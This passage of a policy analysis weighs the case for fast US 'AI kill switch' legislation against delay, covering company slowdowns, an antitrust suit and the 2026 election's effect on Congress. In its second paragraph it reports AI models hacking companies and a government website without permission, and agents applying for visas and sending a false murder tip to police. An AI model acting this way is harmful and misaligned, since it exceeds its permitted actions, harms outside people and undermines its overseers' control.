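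Supporters of faster action would answer that officials improvised in June because Congress hadn't given them a proper procedure. They would also deny that Congress is rushing, since Thune and Klobuchar's bill dates from 2023. Committees can correct a bad definition in a few weeks if leaders let them meet. One sentence saying that an attack on an outside system counts even if it begins in a test would deal with much of the kill switch problem.

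In a 6 August interview reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued against delay, saying that models were already hacking companies without permission. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Events in the following months supported the factual part of their case. In October, OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website, and Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas and had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If that is right, legislators would have a harder problem to solve in 2028 than they do now.

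Opponents can reply that none of these incidents came close to killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and that companies can restrain themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, without a law requiring it, which supports the case for voluntary action. But the New York Times reported the same week that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. Competing companies also may not be free to slow down together. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their coordinated slowdown broke competition law.

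Lehane's argument also has a weakness that Lieu's doesn't, because a quick federal law could do lasting damage if it were weak and replaced stronger state laws. Waiting would then be safer than passing it, even for someone who thinks the danger is urgent. A power to demand records or suspend one model for 45 days would do limited harm if Congress got it slightly wrong, because each order would expire.

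Congress could pass the temporary power first and argue about state laws later, but the two are tied together in negotiations. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes state regulation of frontier models, said there would be no compromise with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unless she became serious about overriding state laws. Many Democrats refuse to override them. A short emergency bill is the least risky law to write quickly, but it may be among the hardest to pass because it would remove one side's best reason to negotiate.

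### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This doesn't show that most voters want a kill switch, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices or noise. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which are much clearer evidence of what they wanted.

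The new majority will be able to hold as many hearings as it likes. Jeffries is due to replace Johnson as Speaker in January, and Democratic committee chairs can then issue subpoenas, which the party could only request in 2026. Passing a law will be much harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted. In November Politico reported that Trahan might advance the Frontier Act without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.
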